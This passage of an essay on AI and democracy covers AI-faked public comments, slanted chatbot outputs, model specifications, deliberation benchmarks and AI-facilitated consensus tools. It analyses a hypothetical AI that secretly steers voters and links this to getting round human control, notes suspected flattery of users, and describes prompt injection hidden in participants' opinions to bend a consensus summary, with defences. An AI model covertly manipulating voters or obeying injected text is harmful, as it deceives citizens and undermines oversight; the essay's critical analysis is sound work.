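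The evidence for the slants is better than the evidence for their amplification. The simulation assumes that people who use the AI let it edit every post, and that readers average the posts they see as though these were the writers' own views. In the simulation, nobody argues back, and no party or union tells its members what to think. People's habits could also change before their opinions do. For more than two years, LinkedIn had a button that rewrote users' posts, but it withdrew the button soon after the researchers submitted their paper.

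### What governments hear

Churchill wanted public opinion to guide ministers continuously, and between elections ministers learn about it largely from letters, consultations and polls. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to 7,200 American state legislators, as they describe in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023). People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the others. Legislators answered both kinds equally often on three issues, and on the other three they answered the AI's emails only 2 per cent less often on average. If 120 people write to a legislator in favour of a bill and 80 write against it, someone with a chatbot can reverse the balance in minutes by adding 100 opposing letters.

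Faking public opinion is an old practice, but AI removes one way of detecting it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all internet traffic alike. More than eight million comments supporting repeal came from bots, and more than 90 per cent were not unique. This repetition exposed the campaign, but a language model could have worded every comment differently. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, blame broadband providers for millions of fraudulent comments and say a 19-year-old student submitted millions opposing repeal.

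Checking identities would stop invented people from commenting, but officials would still lose some information. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a long, well-argued comment used to show that somebody had taken trouble over it. If everyone drafts with AI, officials can no longer use the quality or number of comments to judge how much real citizens care.

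Schneier and Sanders see a benefit in the same change. Agencies have always found general complaints easy to ignore. They have paid more attention to specific ones, which most people lack the time or knowledge to write without AI. By one estimate from 2025, people used AI for a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials may therefore hear from a wider range of people while learning less about how strongly any of them feel. Agencies also use AI to sort submissions, and a better letter doesn't help a citizen if the sorting makes it easier for officials to ignore her.

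Polls have been safer, but pollsters can lie without AI. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to inventing results in two prominent American races and called it a "short-term social experiment".

An elected government that believed fake letters would repeat the mistake of China's leaders, who trusted false harvest reports during the famine. A dishonest minister could also dismiss real letters as fake. But a by-election defeat or a hundred thousand people in a London street is still hard to fake, and the poll tax fell largely because of signals like these. AI therefore damages Churchill's hope that the people should "continuously rule" more than it damages voters' power to dismiss a government, which Popper emphasized.

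### Who sets the slant

In the example of the shared adviser, whoever decides what the AI recommends controls about a thousand votes out of 10,001, while everyone else has one. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a small real case of this kind of influence. The social network X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. They applied X's published instructions for this feature to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. When the post supported abortion rights, 35 per cent of the statements backed it and 10 per cent contradicted it. When the post opposed abortion rights, most of the statements backed it and 4 per cent contradicted it.

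The researchers removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The one that called for "challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for most of the difference, and without it the bias was not statistically significant on either of their two measures. The experiment shows that a platform can tilt what its users read by editing one line of its guidelines. However, the sample covers one topic and fewer than eighty posts, and nobody has shown that the feature changed any reader's opinion.

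Unequal influence does not by itself violate equal say. Eloquent speakers have always moved more votes than dull ones, and Kolodny's theory requires an equal opportunity to influence the laws, not equal success. But the few people who write a chatbot's instructions have an opportunity that other citizens lack. Their influence also fails Christiano's test that people must be able to see that they are equals. Citizens can see that everyone has one vote, but they usually cannot see a chatbot's instructions, and could in this case only because X had published them.

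The slants in the edited posts are different because they appeared even though the researchers had told the models to preserve the meaning. An accidental slant doesn't put anyone above anyone else, but it makes a majority just as unreliable as a deliberate one does. The difference is smaller once a company knows about the slant and decides to leave it in place. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see a related problem when governments run on AI from a few developers. The values those companies have built in can then displace the judgement of elected officials, and voters cannot dismiss the companies as they can the officials.

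### Newspapers, rivals and publics

Democracies had powerful sources shared by many voters before AI chatbots. After several British newspapers, including *The Sun*, switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz estimated that between a tenth and a quarter of their readers switched too. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Those effects are as large as any that chatbots have plausibly had on a national vote, and Britain and the United States have both voted several governments out since then.

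This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes elections useless. It is less reassuring about the future, because a chatbot gives each person a private answer that no opponent sees, whereas a newspaper prints the same thing for all its readers, who mostly know its politics, and its opponents can read it and reply. However, anybody can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times and publish the results, as researchers did with Grok, which nobody could have done with the party canvassers who used to talk to voters on their doorsteps.

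Competition could remove most of the problem if the competing AI systems made different mistakes. Suppose the tenth of voters who follow an AI divide evenly among five systems, each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The majority of the 10,001 voters is then right about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when there is a single AI. But if all five systems are wrong together on one question in ten, the majority can be right at most about 90 per cent of the time, no matter how many more systems enter the market.

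Existing AI systems do share errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants in all five families of models, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same internet text. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network of pro-Kremlin websites, which repeats the same articles across hundreds of addresses that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. One propagandist could therefore mislead several rival systems at once. The systems still differ on some issues, such as abortion. The model that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied most closely nudged posts in favour of abortion rights, while Grok's explanations leaned the other way.

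AI swarms deployed with good intentions probably could not cancel out malicious ones. Schroeder and colleagues note that platforms often reward outrage and fear, and that honest campaigners will not use false identities.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object that most of this research treats politics as a set of individuals whose beliefs a machine might change. They start from Dewey's idea of a public, a group of people who recognise a shared problem and organise to deal with it. People work out what they want largely through such groups, which then bargain with one another. On this view, whether a chatbot moves someone's opinion by two points matters less than whether she belongs to a union, church or tenants' association that can act on what its members know.

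Their main example is ISAIAH, an organisation in Minnesota that brings together churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and parts of its rural base approved. Its leaders had spent years meeting regularly to bargain over their differences, and they kept the coalition together. The next year, ISAIAH helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate where the majority party led by one seat.

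This is the most useful of the replies, because error correction has always depended on people who could organise a complaint. Groups also give a country many separate sources of opinion, even though members copy their leaders much as readers copy a newspaper. But Farrell and Han worry that campaigns will use AI to assemble voters one by one with tailored messages, and that voters gathered this way will have no loyalty to one another when their interests divide. Groups that meet online also face a danger from swarms. A landlord could use software to pose as forty helpful new members of a tenants' association, and the real members would then be making compromises with people who do not exist.

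## Whether an AI that knows better should steer voters

In May 2017 Swiss voters approved, by 58.2 per cent to 41.8, an energy law that banned new nuclear power stations. Suppose the ban was a mistake. Nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal or gas for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a country that gives it up may end up burning more coal and gas. Suppose also that a popular AI system had worked this out in 2017 and could have persuaded nine in every hundred voters to switch from yes to no, enough to defeat the law. Its owners could have told it to raise the subject with Swiss users and argue against the law without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them.

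The AI considered here is right, and its owners want only a better law. An AI that was wrong, or that served its owners' interests, would plainly be a danger to elections.

### The argument for steering

People who value democracy for its results will find it hard to object to an AI steering voters, because they already think that some policies are better than others and that elections are worth having partly because they produce the better ones. Suppose a majority chooses the better policy 60 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Ten referendums would produce an average of four mistakes without steering and one with it, and some of those mistakes would kill people.

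Parties, advertisers and newspapers influence voters even if the AI stays quiet. The Swiss, for example, voted six years after Fukushima had filled the news. If the AI's owners can foresee that this influence will lead the public into a mistake, they can't easily claim that doing nothing is neutral.

Nobody should want an AI that shares the public's errors. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, positively than negatively, and he is glad that the main chatbots don't share this view. A chatbot that matched the median American would also be unsure about evolution. He thinks democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, but doesn't require private products to repeat what most people think. He is right, but an AI can disagree with the public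 when asked without setting out to change the public's mind.

### What the case for procedure says in reply

The example assumed that the AI was right. In 2017 its owners could have judged it only by its record, and a record is most informative on questions where the answer is soon known. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, while the results of an energy law take decades to appear. This reply gets weaker as the record gets longer, so on its own it limits the questions on which anyone should trust an AI but does not rule out trusting it.

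The case for democratic procedure is stronger against an AI that steers voters than against one that advises them, because persuading people and being right are different skills. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI that became more persuasive often became less accurate. Every owner who wants to steer voters will believe that his AI knows better, including the owners who are mistaken, and if the steering is secret, voters cannot tell which owners are right.

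Another reply is that everyone would share the AI's mistakes, as they did with the single adviser whose errors a majority could not outvote. One shared mistake is still better than four separate ones, unless it lasts much longer. Suppose a public that judges for itself takes five years to notice and drop a bad policy, so it has twenty years of bad policy from four mistakes. The steered public makes only one mistake, but it asks the same AI how the policy is working, and the AI, which still rates the policy as good, answers that it is working. If that mistake lasts twenty-five years, the steered country does worse.

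This reply therefore succeeds against an AI that steers how people judge results as well as how they vote on proposals. It has much less force against one that argues about a proposal but leaves people to judge the results themselves. The real Swiss decision stayed open to correction, and in 2024 the government said it wanted to lift the ban.

The last reply is about who made the decision. If a hidden campaign had defeated the law, the law's supporters could have asked why they should accept the result. Waldron's answer is that they had the same part in the decision as everyone else, but this would have been false, because the AI's owners had a far larger part. The owners' being right would not have justified that, because, as Estlund argues about experts, being correct does not give anyone authority over others.

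This reply is the most secure of the three because it doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. But it must allow for influence, since a voter persuaded by a friend or a newspaper has still decided. A secret campaign takes away her usual protection against persuasion, because she doesn't know that she should allow for the source's aims or look for the other side's case.

### If the AI is honest

If the AI tells her at the start that it favours new reactors and will try to persuade her, she can treat it as she would a campaigner at the door, and the objection that she has not made the decision herself mostly fails. The AI would probably lose some influence, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who think a model is politically biased are harder for it to persuade. Any influence lost through disclosure depended on a mistaken belief that the AI was neutral.

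Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on AI and public debate, that a system could be fully transparent about how it works and still manipulate people. For example, its owners could publish a plan to frighten voters and then carry it out.

An AI that gives only true reasons can mislead too, by leaving others out. If there are six good arguments for new reactors and six against, a chatbot can present only the six in favour without saying anything false. Checking each claim wouldn't show a voter what the chatbot left out, and she may not manage to check them all, since a persuasive AI can make dozens in one conversation. If the AI gives the best reasons on both sides, she can use her own judgement instead of trusting the AI's. It is then informing her rather than steering her, even if she changes her mind.

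The comparison with a good encyclopedia is the most favourable to the AI. Millions of people rely on the same encyclopedia without checking it and share its errors, yet few think this spoils elections. One reason is that every reader sees the same page, so a single expert who finds an error can get it corrected for everyone. Another is that the editors do not choose which page each voter sees before a referendum, whereas an AI that steers voters does. An AI as reliable as an encyclopedia would remove most of the worry about verification, at least on matters of fact, and would rarely cause shared mistakes, but if it steered voters, the decision would still not be their own.

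It would also settle only part of the question. People can look up the number of deaths from coal in an encyclopedia, but not how much weight to give those deaths against the burden of guarding nuclear waste for thousands of years, and nobody can show that an AI is right about that more often than the Swiss. An honest AI may therefore change a great many votes by telling people things they did not know, but its owners have no good argument for hiding the aim, or half of the reasons, from voters.

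### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both reject steering. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. On disputed political questions it should present the main views fairly and generally not volunteer its own, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. If a Swiss voter had used such a model to follow the 2017 debate, it should have answered plainly about deaths from coal and presented both sides of the argument about the ban.

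The constitution also makes a version of the argument about verification, applied to Anthropic's own product. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI even when it is confident that it is right, because training is imperfect and a given model could have harmful values or mistaken views. They are writing about control over AI, not elections, but a model that should not trust its own confidence when people try to correct it has no better reason to trust that confidence about how Switzerland should vote. In *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion of the document, one participant reports that a number of acquaintances prefer OpenAI's approach, which they see as training models simply to follow instructions. They think a model with long-term goals may more easily conclude that it has to get round human control for the greater good. Secretly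 steering an election would be a mild case of getting round human control in this way.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI considers it steering to emphasize selectively, leave out viewpoints, conceal relevant facts or refuse to discuss a controversial topic. The document describes an assistant's purpose as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should normally explain the considerations without taking a side, but it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views among the rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI has updated the document since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* do not mention political topics among the changes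 of December 2025 or August 2026.

OpenAI allows its models to persuade users who ask for it. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change his mind, it should try. The rule is looser for businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, a user asks what it believes, and the model argues against the policy as though the view were its own. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. It does not allow outside businesses to bias ChatGPT in this way, and it can act against businesses that deceive people. Still, its rules are stricter about the model having a hidden agenda of its own than about a business giving it one.

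In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why a model should not act on the company's own idea of what is good for society. It also promises not to use its behind-the-scenes instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, which rules out the Swiss scheme.

Deciding what balance requires is harder. OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well evidence supports it. These can conflict when an AI knows better than the public. On factual questions, such as how many people nuclear power kills, OpenAI tells its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. But whether to ban new reactors is partly a question of values, so a model has to judge where the facts end. A participant in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of the first version of the Model Spec, thought that presenting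 both sides was too crude and wanted models to distinguish sharply between facts and values. That distinction suits the Swiss case, where the facts about deaths are fairly clear and the values are not.

Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish in these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on OpenAI's, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so its scores are not evidence about OpenAI's current models.

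Companies also write the rules themselves. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, use rules on AI persuasion to illustrate how a company could give up that power in stages. At first the company decides alone. Then a representative group of citizens advises it, later the citizens draft rules that it may veto, and after that their rules bind it. In the last two stages, the company first commits to consulting the citizens whenever certain conditions arise, then loses control over when and how it consults them. Anthropic has tried something like the second stage. It asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles and used one of them in training a model it released. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that Anthropic should keep its current constitution easy to amend for now, but objects that the document does not say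 who has to approve a change.

### Deliberation as a yardstick

Chatbots will change people's opinions even if developers follow all these rules, because people learn from them. Judging whether the change is healthy requires a standard that does not assume which opinions are correct. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in the average answer is an estimate of how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider the question.

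The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Conversations on the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had changed their views.

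Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a chat as they had after deliberation. This relationship was statistically significant for the questions on national policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. So the models' statements about the subject seem to have changed people's opinions.

The table shows where the resemblance ended. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The first row covers the national policy questions, and the second covers all the questions.

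| Change in | After deliberation | After talking to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Deliberation brought people's views closer together, but the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than a neighbour with opposing views would, though they did not test this. Views spread further apart among chatbot users, but the increase was not clearly different from the control group's (p = 0.07), so it is safest not to conclude that the chatbots increased disagreement.

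The benchmark is good evidence that these models were not pushing Americans in an eccentric direction of their own, but weaker evidence that they pushed people towards the truth. Organisers choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and both they and the chatbots may be passing on what educated people believed at the time. Even with a significant correlation, opinion on many individual proposals could have moved the opposite way. The researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the polls, and about half of their proposals concerned chatbots.

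They found no overall difference between the six models' effects, although users rated the models quite differently. This eases the fear that one company will tilt an election. But it also weakens the hope that rival chatbots will correct one another, because models that move people in the same way may also mislead them in the same way.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A chatbot trained this way could score well by pushing each user towards the expected answer, which would be steering even if matching the polls seems a respectable goal.

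### Helping citizens deliberate

Developers could instead use AI to help citizens talk to one another, which is how deliberation seems to reduce disagreement. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of British people wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted support. The model then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Members generally preferred the revised statement to one written by a human mediator, and the groups ended up less divided than they began.

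At least by design, this system promotes no view, so it avoids the Swiss problem. Enríquez and colleagues argue that its main benefit is scale. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, because somebody has to recruit, pay and guide them. Software can ask thousands of people to reflect before they post, summarise what they write, and moderate the discussion at little extra cost per person. They would keep AI out of the decision itself, and they want it to reduce the work of finding information but not the work of thinking about other people's views, since that thinking is what changes minds.

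Summarising is the step that needs the most scrutiny. Enríquez and colleagues note that models' summaries tend to under-represent minority views. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group has no single will for a machine to discover. Some tools select statements that people who usually disagree both support, but a designer who chose a different rule would get a different "common ground" from the same opinions. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think that citizens should use such statements as a guide to where they might go, and that governments should never treat them as binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one selected voter and then announces who will govern.

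Research on "digital twins", models that predict a particular citizen's views, makes the story less remote. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices between 67 policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than assuming that everyone backs every proposal from their own side. A twin could point out a proposal that its owner would want to know about, but if it voted on her behalf, she would lose the chance to change her mind.

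Gudiño-Rosero also studied how an attacker could hijack a consensus tool. Because people take part by writing ordinary text, a participant can hide a command in what looks like an opinion. In a discussion of a new bypass, someone might write that the summary must report general support for the road, and a vulnerable model might do so. Using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment, he found that such attacks can amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus, and that their success depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's style of argument. He tested defences that detect suspicious text, turn each opinion into a structured record before the model sees it, and train the model to reason about what people actually think.

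Defences of this kind make the tool harder to capture, but a simpler one is to let participants vote on the final statement, since they would probably reject a manipulated summary that misreported them. If officials read the summary and act on it before participants see it, the manipulation may go unnoticed. This is a good practical reason for Revel and Pénigaud's rule that the output should not bind anyone.

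### Locking democracy in

The discussion so far has been about whether AI threatens or helps democracy, on the assumption that democracy is worth keeping. Churchill's remark also supports a different conclusion. If democracy is merely the least bad form of government that people have tried, then they should want a good one and make do with democracy until somebody finds it.

People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, fear that whoever controlled it could defeat every court, legislature and army, so democracy would last only as long as the controllers wished. One possible safeguard is an AI that refuses any order to end democracy. To be reliable, it would have to refuse everyone, including future citizens who had found a better form of government, so it would prevent tyranny by making democracy permanent.

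The history of democracy shows how serious this drawback could be. An AI built in 1850 to protect democracy, as most democrats then understood it, would have protected elections in which women could not vote. Its builders might have seen their mistake later, but if they could still change the AI, a tyrant who captured them could change it too.

Democracies can replace parts of themselves peacefully, though. New Zealanders voted in 1993 to change their electoral system, and in 2011 they voted in another referendum to keep the new one. A safeguard could protect only voters' power to review and reverse such changes, and leave everything else open, including the current form of elections.

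An invented example shows what that power is worth. Suppose a new form of government has a 70 per cent chance of being better than the present one, by 1 per decade, and a 30 per cent chance of being worse, by 2 per decade. The table gives the average result over a hundred years. With a review, voters judge the new form once, after ten years, and either keep it or return to the old one.

| Rule | Average gain over a century |
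|---|---|
| Never change | 0 |
| Change permanently | 1.0 |
| Change, with a review by voters who are right 50% of the time | 0.6 |
| Change, with a review by voters who are right 60% of the time | 1.7 |
| Change, with a review by voters who are right 75% of the time | 3.5 |

The critics are right that locking in the present form of government gives up every possible improvement. But a permanent change is also a poor choice. Keeping the power to go back is better if voters are right more than about 54 per cent of the time, and they can still keep the new form if it is superior. This rule blocks only a form of government that people could never abandon. Such a form could in principle be the best of all, but people would have to accept it before they could find out.

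Independent central banks and constitutional rights are compatible with protecting the power of review, even though they work partly because they are hard to undo. A country can end its central bank's independence with a new law, and most constitutions include a procedure for amendment. How hard such institutions should be to undo is open to argument, and a safeguard for the power of review can leave that argument to each generation.

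Somebody would still have to tell the AI what counts as a fair review, and could get it wrong. The safeguard therefore needs to be correctable, just as institutions do, and it is dangerous to build one that nobody can alter. For now Anthropic has chosen AI that people can correct, because it wants above all to avoid unrecoverable mistakes. That choice moves the problem to the people who do the correcting, and voters cannot dismiss them.
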